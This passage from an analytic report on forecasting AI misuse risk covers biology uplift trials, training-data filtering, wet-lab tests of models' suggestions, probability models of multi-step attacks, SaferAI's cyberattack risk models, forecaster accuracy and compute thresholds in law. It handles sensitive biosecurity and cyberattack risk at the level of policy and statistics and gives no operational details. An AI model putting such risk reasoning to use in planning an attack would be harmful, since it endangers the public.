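The wider disagreement is about which skills an attack requires. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that obtaining materials, growing and stabilising an organism, testing it and releasing it are separate obstacles, and that AI substantially helps only with the first. Active Site's volunteers tried to grow cells and produce a harmless virus, but the trial did not cover release. Nobody should publish the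 details that would show whether Jia and colleagues or Olvera are right, so outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of specialists who disagree.

AI may lower parts of the tacit knowledge barrier, even if that barrier is high today. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. It uses raw data because real laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Recognising common failures is in the middle of SecureBio's scale, and a model that did it reliably would give novices some of the judgement they lack. Novices would still have to run the right check and record the result properly.

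### Taking knowledge away, and adding it

Another way to test a cause is to remove it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this to test whether a model's dangerous biological knowledge depends on particular training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) from scratch, filtering text on dual-use biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one and showed no decline in unrelated abilities.

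The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models with safeguards added after training. This is useful evidence about why the help failed, because safeguards added afterwards may only hide an ability, while the filtered models seem never to have acquired it. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool.

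That exception is important for predicting misuse, because filtering the training data may only slow down a user who can find the relevant text and give it to the model. Filtering should matter most when the knowledge is hard to find or users don't know what to look for.

The experiment doesn't show how much the knowledge matters to an attack. The researchers measured that knowledge with proxy questions, so their results share the weaknesses of those questions. The filter also removed many documents at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. The models were small by 2026 standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Filtering would probably not have changed the result of Active Site's DNA assembly task, since choosing compatible pieces requires only standard molecular biology.

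Researchers can also add knowledge to the prompt and see whether it helps. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents that operate specialised biology software. Its prompts contained increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users who know more. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, performance should have risen with each increase in detail.

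Performance rose on some tasks when agents were given more biological detail, but not reliably, and on one task many models did worse. Agents often failed because they made mistakes in handling data or in running the software without supervision, which the extra detail did not address. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a user with deep knowledge of biology may find it hard to predict which information will help an agent use a particular tool.

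Many models scored around 80% when asked to identify a software tool for a stated function, but all of them did worse when they had to work out what a realistic project required. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything still did noticeably worse. A developer who tested only the questions that stated the function would have overestimated how well the agents could plan the work. Since no people took part, the experiment can't show whether a human partner would have corrected the agents' mistakes or added new ones.

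### Trying a model's suggestions in the laboratory

Researchers can also test advice by carrying it out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, in which researchers used GPT-5 to try to improve a standard procedure for copying a harmless gene in bacteria. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten changes to the way the procedure joins DNA. Scientists tested them against the standard procedure and gave the model the best results. They answered its clarifying questions but contributed no ideas.

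The model also made 13 proposals for the next stage, getting the DNA into bacteria. Together, the best changes from the two stages produced 79 times as many verified copies from the same amount of starting DNA.

OpenAI's most informative test was to remove parts of the new procedure. GPT-5 had added two proteins to the procedure for joining DNA and also changed its temperatures and timing, so any of these changes could have caused the improvement. The procedure did worse when the scientists left out one or both proteins. This is good evidence that the proteins contributed, though OpenAI still presents its detailed account of how they work together as a hypothesis.

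The new proteins, however, were a minor part of the 79-fold gain. They improved the joining stage 2.6-fold, while a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria improved the next stage 36-fold. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 94, reasonably close to the measured 79. OpenAI calls the combination "additive", but adding them would give only about 39. The proteins were the scientifically novel idea, so an evaluation that scored only novelty would have missed most of the practical benefit.

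Testing many ideas and keeping the best can also make chance look like skill. OpenAI measured each of the 44 joining procedures only once in the first screen. If none of them worked and each had a 5% chance of looking successful, the probability of at least one false success would be about 90%. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. They then confirmed the final procedures in three independent experiments, which makes the main result credible despite the noisy screen.

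The experiment shows that a 2025 model could improve real laboratory work when trained scientists carried out its suggestions, but we can't infer from it what a novice would have achieved with the same advice. The task also gave clear results within a day or two, so the model could correct its mistakes quickly. That would be much harder if each attempt took weeks or failed for no visible reason. OpenAI compared GPT-5's procedures with the standard one, not with what a biologist might have found in the same number of attempts.

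A robot provided an unexpected test of manual skill when it carried out both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improved version helped the robot and human scientists by similar factors, 2.13 and 2.39, but the robot produced about ten times fewer bacterial colonies with either procedure. Careful handling evidently affected the yield. Someone who needs only a few successes could tolerate that loss, but it might cause a task with many such steps to fail.

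Simulation can test the planning side of automation without physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design tests of its own results. However, a simulation includes only the physical difficulties that its designers thought to build in. This limitation matters because execution can go badly even when the plan is correct, as it did when OpenAI's robot lost about nine tenths of the yield while carrying out a correct plan.

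It is harder to credit a model with a laboratory result when several things change at once. In another project, GPT-5 and the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 experiments on making protein outside living cells and cut the cost from $698 to $422 per gram. According to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), the largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data analysis tools. But the scientists improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time. The lower cost is real, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. To find out, the team would have had to test each change without the other.

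The same problem affects newer and more impressive work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the results reflect the performance of the whole system. That performance may be the right thing to measure when forecasting misuse if an attacker could get the same specialised models and knew how to combine them. Otherwise, it is weak evidence of how much GPT-6.2 would help someone who had only a chat window.

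## How do results on single steps add up to a forecast of harm?

Most trials and laboratory tests measure only one or a few steps of a pathway. A forecast of harm also has to cover the steps that nobody can safely test and the other pathways an attacker might take. Engineers who assess safety-critical systems have a similar problem, and Murray and colleagues borrow two of their methods. In event tree analysis, engineers start from one event and trace its possible consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from the disaster and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both methods use two rules of probability for their calculations.

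### Multiplying steps and combining routes

When every step of a pathway has to succeed, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step:

P(pathway) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of success at the first step, and each later p is the chance for someone who has completed all the earlier steps.

When an attacker can try several independent routes, at least one works unless they all fail:

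P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ)

Here each q is the chance that one whole route succeeds.

In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each step has a 30% chance of success without AI. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If AI multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4, this rises to 1.3%, more than five times as high. But if there is also a second, untested route with a 1% chance of success with or without AI, the total chance of success rises only from 1.24% to 2.29%.

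| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five steps | 30% | 42% | 1.4 |
| The tested route | 0.24% | 1.31% | 5.4 |
| The untested route | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| At least one of the two | 1.24% | 2.29% | 1.8 |

The last row depends on the assumption that AI doesn't help with the untested route. If AI made that route 5.4 times as likely to succeed too, the total would be 6.6%, and most of it would come from the untested route.

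The second formula also assumes that the attacker can try both routes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) labels alternatives "OR" if an attacker can try them all and "CHOICE" if the attacker can try only one. In the example, an attacker who can try only one route and picks the better one has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 1.3% chance with it, so the fivefold uplift on the tested route would make little difference.

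Sceptics of AI biorisk often use the first formula. Olvera points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of success overall, and argues that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of them. That is right about any one attacker, but if AI raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, and the expected number of successful attacks would be nearly six times as high.

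### How uncertainty compounds

The example's factor of 1.4 is close to the 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task in Active Site's trial. If the true factor is in that range and is the same for all five steps, the combined factor could be between 0.2 (0.74⁵) and 123 (2.62⁵). The chance of completing the tested route with AI could therefore be between 0.05% and 30%.

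The range would be narrower if each step had its own factor and the errors were independent, because overestimates at some steps would partly offset underestimates at others. If the errors were also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor would lie between about 1.3 and 22. The wider range is probably more accurate, because a model that is good at helping with one laboratory task is likely to be good at helping with others.

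Researchers would need to know the shared per-step factor to within about 15% to know the combined factor to within a factor of two. No estimate for an individual task in Active Site's trial was that precise. Even for accurate pipetting, the interval ran from 0.89 to 1.25.

### What breaks the formulas

Multiplying the average success rates for each step underestimates how many people will complete a whole task when the same people tend to succeed at every step. Suppose a task has five steps, and one person in five has an 80% chance at each step while the other four have a 17.5% chance. The average at each step is 30%, but about 6.6% of people would complete all five steps, nearly all of them from the skilled fifth. That is 27 times the 0.24% that multiplying the averages gives.

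Active Site's results show the same pattern. Among people with AI models, 69% grew cells, 16% assembled DNA and 18% produced a harmless virus. Multiplying these rates gives 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three tasks. In the control group, the product is 1.2%, compared with the 6.6% who completed all three. This is partly because people couldn't attempt some tasks until they had completed others, so the rates for later tasks already included earlier failures. A forecaster using these products would have expected a risk ratio of about 1.7, but the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

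To avoid this error, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. But they still treat every step as either a success or a failure, so their calculation leaves out how well a step succeeded. For example, an intruder who gets into a network but leaves traces has succeeded at that step, yet may be more likely to fail at a later one.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. If the attacker in the five-step example can try each step three times, the chance of passing each step rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance of completing the route rises from 0.24% to 12%. Three attempts at the whole route, each from the beginning, raise it to only 0.7%. To retry a single step, the attacker must notice the failure and still have the time and materials to continue. Extra attempts don't help an attacker who repeats the same mistake,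 such as using a wrong design.

AI makes a smaller relative difference to an attacker who can retry. With three attempts at each step, raising the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 42% raises the chance of completing the route from 12% to 34%, a factor of 2.8, compared with 5.4 without retries. However, AI could make retries possible by helping people recognise failures sooner.

In cybercrime, an attacker may collect email addresses and write the malicious software once, then send it to thousands of targets. Murray and colleagues treat these shared preparations as certain to succeed and multiply only the probabilities of the steps repeated for each target. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

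Attackers can also buy some of the steps. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into computer systems and sell the stolen login details to others, who may use them for ransomware. If the attacker in the example buys two of the five steps, the chance of success is 2.7% without AI and 7.4% with it. The buyer is much more likely to succeed than someone who does all five steps alone, but AI multiplies the buyer's chance by only 2.7. A forecast that assumes every attacker does all five steps would understate the danger and overstate how many times AI multiplies it.

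Finally, better odds may persuade more people to try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compares someone who expects building a weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, to someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. The second person seems more likely to try. The number of attempts would then rise along with the chance of success, so a forecaster who held the number of attempts constant would underestimate the increase in risk.

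Records of past attempts are a poor guide to how many people try. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. A forecast based on their figure would be over 30 times as high as one based on the public record.

### Which attackers reach the end of the chain

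Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a simple model to work out whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological threat. In the model, an actor who intends harm must pass several independent steps to cause a biological event. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for powerful ones. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

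*Who Should We Fear More* nonetheless concludes that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, unless the chain of steps is short. A simplified example shows why. One well-funded programme has a 95% chance of completing each step, 1,000 amateurs each have a 30% chance, and all of them try. With ten steps, the programme has about 100 times as many expected successes as all the amateurs combined. With six steps, they are about equal. With three steps, the amateurs together have about 30 times as many as the programme.

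AI could therefore change who is most dangerous as well as how dangerous they are. If it removes a few steps, or makes them easy enough that almost everyone passes, the threat may shift from governments and large groups to individuals. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who gets through, and an average over all the steps can hide this. If someone has a 90% chance of passing each of four steps and a 1% chance of passing the fifth, making the first four certain would raise their overall chance of success only from 0.66% to 1%.

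Their chain is useful for reasoning about kinds of attackers, but it gives no estimate of the current risk. Righetti's report, written for the research organisation GovAI, attempts one for a single scenario: a virus attack by one person or a very small group that causes an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
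- the share who could also deal with the planning and avoid being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. He draws his evidence from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

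Righetti connects the calculation to AI tests by imagining two trial results. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a full virus-making procedure within three months from 1% to 11%. In the other, AI enables the graduates to write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. He estimates that if both happened and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Active Site's trial, which used somewhat different tasks and volunteers, found no increase in the share who finished, so the estimate describes a possible future model, not the models of mid-2025.

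The number of people capable of the attack rises elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, partly because they know more about the possibility, and AI adds mostly people from the less motivated groups. His central values give biologists with doctorates about 70% of the risk without AI and under 20% with it, which is the shift towards weaker actors that Sandberg and Nelson predicted. (His summary table labels the third quantity as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his own count of capable biologists fits much better if it is the share who get through.)

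The forecast depends heavily on one of its least certain assumptions, which no laboratory trial can test. Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would try twice as often with AI, because their odds of success would be better. Multiplying his central values gives a yearly risk of about 1.4% with AI, a little above the 1.0% from his simulation. Without the doubling, the same multiplication gives about 0.8%.

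The 90% range around Righetti's 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These agree fairly well with his, but the reviewers had read his analysis, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. His calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumptions people would have to disagree about to get different answers.

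### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and Quarks, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, and their co-authors applied a similar method to cyberattacks in December 2025. They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from each success to give an expected loss in dollars per year.

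They broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They used historical data to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Then they estimated how every quantity would change if the attacker had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

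No data connect solving a benchmark task with succeeding in a real attack, so people had to judge the connection. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited each made about 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts discussed their reasoning in a workshop, then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

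Software then drew random values from these ranges many times and multiplied them to get a distribution of losses. In each draw, it took all the values from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step probably expects it to help with the others too, so mixing experts' answers at random would have made the combined estimate look more certain than it was.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without it. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing. Expected losses were higher still if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario.

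The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them. But part of the fall seems to come from the estimating method. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, which raised their averages. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average could fall even when they thought AI made little difference.

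The best check on the simulated experts is the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the other three quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

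The human experts weren't necessarily closer to the truth. A few very high values pulled their average increase above the middle half of their combined distribution. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

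Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and that seems right. They assume attackers get past all the AI system's safeguards and leave out any improvement in defences. The method also works poorly for attacks that don't yet happen. If nobody of a given skill level attempts a certain attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero. Multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to guess the new number directly.

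The general method has an advantage over vague warnings because its predictions can be checked against actual losses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and yearly losses hardly change, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

### How good are the forecasters?

All these risk models depend on people's ability to judge what a test result means for later steps. Two biology surveys with checkable forecasts provide some evidence of how well people do this.

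The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

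The conditional estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus, and at 1.5% if it got a good result on a written test. The first condition is far closer to actual harm, so it should raise the risk more. The gap is small and may be noise, but the experts seem to have treated the test result as strong evidence of risk.

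They expected safeguards to work well, and lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI systems had measures to stop people bypassing their restrictions and screening of DNA orders and customers was mandatory. The lower figure is a judgement about a combination of policies that nobody had yet tested against this danger.

In the institute's later survey, 77 people predicted the share of volunteers in Active Site's trial who would complete all three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

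| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters, median | 27% | 12% |
| 30 superforecasters, median | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists, median | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Virologists presumably know best how hard the work is, yet they overestimated the novices most. They may have forgotten what it is like to start without a teacher, or pictured the students they usually train.

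This evidence is too limited to conclude that superforecasters are generally better at this. The groups were small, the differences between them weren't statistically significant, and both results came from one trial. Because the actual success rates were low, anyone who tended to guess low would have looked skilled. However, in more than 75% of random resamples of the answers, superforecasters gave the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest.

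The two surveys show errors in opposite directions. Participants in the first expected AI to improve on written tests much more slowly than it did, while forecasters in the second expected it to help people in the laboratory much more than the trial found. The second error matters more for risk models that start from benchmark scores, because those models depend on judgements about how much a system with a given score would help people in practice. Forecasters can replace an outdated benchmark prediction with the latest score, but they have no similar way to correct an exaggerated belief about what the score means.

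Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, although AI had by then met the condition that raised the earlier panel's estimate to 1.5%. The panels and definitions differed, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. But the gap suggests that a forecast conditional on AI gaining a capability may not hold once AI has gained it.

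The middle half of the estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though agreement doesn't make them accurate. The participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so it isn't clear which caused the estimates to converge.

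The researchers then asked participants to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the control group. This fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. With a success rate of 50%, the median was 1.3%.

Risk would rise less than success rates if much of it came from routes that AI doesn't affect, such as accidents in established laboratories. For example, if a third of an original 0.3% risk came from people whose chance of success rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and some may have thought that extra laboratory skill would rarely lead to a successful attack.

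The outbreak forecasts are hard to check, because even if the yearly risk really is 0.7%, almost every year will pass without an outbreak. The forecasts of laboratory success are easier to check. After learning the 2025 results, the median participant expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

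## Can a system's size or general ability stand in for misuse tests?

Uplift trials take months, and forecasts that combine many steps depend on expert judgement, so regulators and developers would like to predict misuse from facts they already have about every new model. A structure-based prediction uses facts about how developers built the model, such as its training compute, size, training data or resemblance to earlier models. An aggregate prediction uses a composite capability score, a single number that summarises the model's results on many benchmarks.

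### Training computation in law

Laws mostly use training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For language models, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process adjusts the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

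That is just above the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

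| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10²³, for models that generate language, images or video | The model counts as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish information about the model, and large companies must also publish a safety framework |
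| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its plans and safety tests to the government |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training computation is the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while a capability test requires a finished model. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. It is also hard to manipulate, because using less computation with the same methods produces a worse model, whereas a developer could lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful.

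Training runs that use more computation also cost more, so a computation threshold tends to exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an indirect measure of its risk. More computation tends to lower a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to come with more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between computation and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Computation would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

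Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine which safeguards are needed. They compare this to US environmental rules under which a full risk assessment follows only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly defends thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to pre-select models. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, but were divided on the role of training compute.

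Misses are a much more serious problem for a first filter than false alarms. The next stage of testing should catch false alarms, but a developer may never test a model that falls below the threshold. The strongest objections therefore concern dangerous models trained with little computation.

### Better methods and more computation at use

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that current thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

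Some of Hooker's examples are weaker than they seem because they compare models by number of parameters rather than training computation. She notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took only about five times as much computation. That is still a large efficiency gain, but it is smaller than the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

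Even if training efficiency improved steadily, a fixed computation threshold would miss more capable models over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, so the small model gains ability without repeating most of the computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the first training run, so it barely changes the total even when it adds a dangerous skill.

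Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in the first and largest training run, partly because fine-tuning used so little by comparison. They accepted that later improvements could help as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 20, but doubted that these would advance a model by several generations. They wrote this in 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Their advice is less sound now, because developers put far more computation into later training. California's law counts that training, which seems the better rule.

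Neither method of counting covers the computation people use when they run the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that enough of this computation could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. A regulator could try to count it, but the total would then depend on how each user runs the model. Ord also notes that the gains may level off. A model at the level of GPT-4, given 100,000 times more computation, might be unable to make good use of most of it.

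As with repeated attempts at a benchmark task, the extra computation helps an attacker most when they can recognise a good result.

### Specialised biology models

A system can also use little computation in training because it is specialised. Biology models, often called biological design tools, predict the shape of proteins or propose new DNA or protein sequences. They learn from biological data instead of mainly from human language. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that such tools need about a hundredth of the computation that general-purpose models need.

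Hindustan Times reported that Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, used the Evo 1 and Evo 2 models to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that infect bacteria. By the usual formula, training even the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA as training data, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

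Lowering the threshold for biology models to 10²³ operations would mean the rule no longer spares small developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler are also unsure whether more computation reliably makes these models more capable, because few studies have measured it and data quality seems to matter much more.

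The US order's threshold of 10²³ for biology models did not separate dangerous models from harmless ones very well. Hooker points out that one protein model had already exceeded it about sixfold but did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also have avoided this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The order has since been revoked, and neither the EU's Act nor California's law has a separate threshold for biology.

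Low computation is therefore poor evidence that a biology model is harmless. But a model's ability to design a sequence doesn't show that it would help a novice, who may lack the expertise that the Stanford and Arc researchers had to choose and test designs. A general-purpose model might supply some of that expertise by running the specialised software for the user, although the agents that Lee and colleagues tested did this unreliably. In that case the danger comes from using the two models together. Hooker objects that thresholds apply to single models even though real products often combine several. Adding up the two models' computation wouldn't solve this, because the total doesn't show whether they work well together.

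### A threshold that the frontier has passed

The EU's threshold has become less selective as training runs have grown. Heim and Koessler reported that the computation used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, after three years the strongest models would exceed a threshold set at their original level by a factor of 64. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One company may have many models, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the number of regulated developers could easily exceed what the experts assumed.

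The Commission can change the figure without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews.

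*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No change to the 10²⁵ threshold appears to have come into force.

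Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as they advance. For misuse, the relevant standard is absolute, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one. As training becomes more efficient, developers will reach that ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better safeguards in society, or good evidence that models above the threshold are harmless, would be reasons to raise it.

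### One score from many benchmarks

A composite capability score avoids some of these problems because it measures what the finished model can do. If a developer gets more ability from the same computation, the score rises. The score also includes gains from reasoning at length, if testers let the model do so.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built such a score from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine, reading and common-sense reasoning. They first rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible between models:

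Sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, and the total, Sᵢ, is the model's composite score. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the differences between models' scores.

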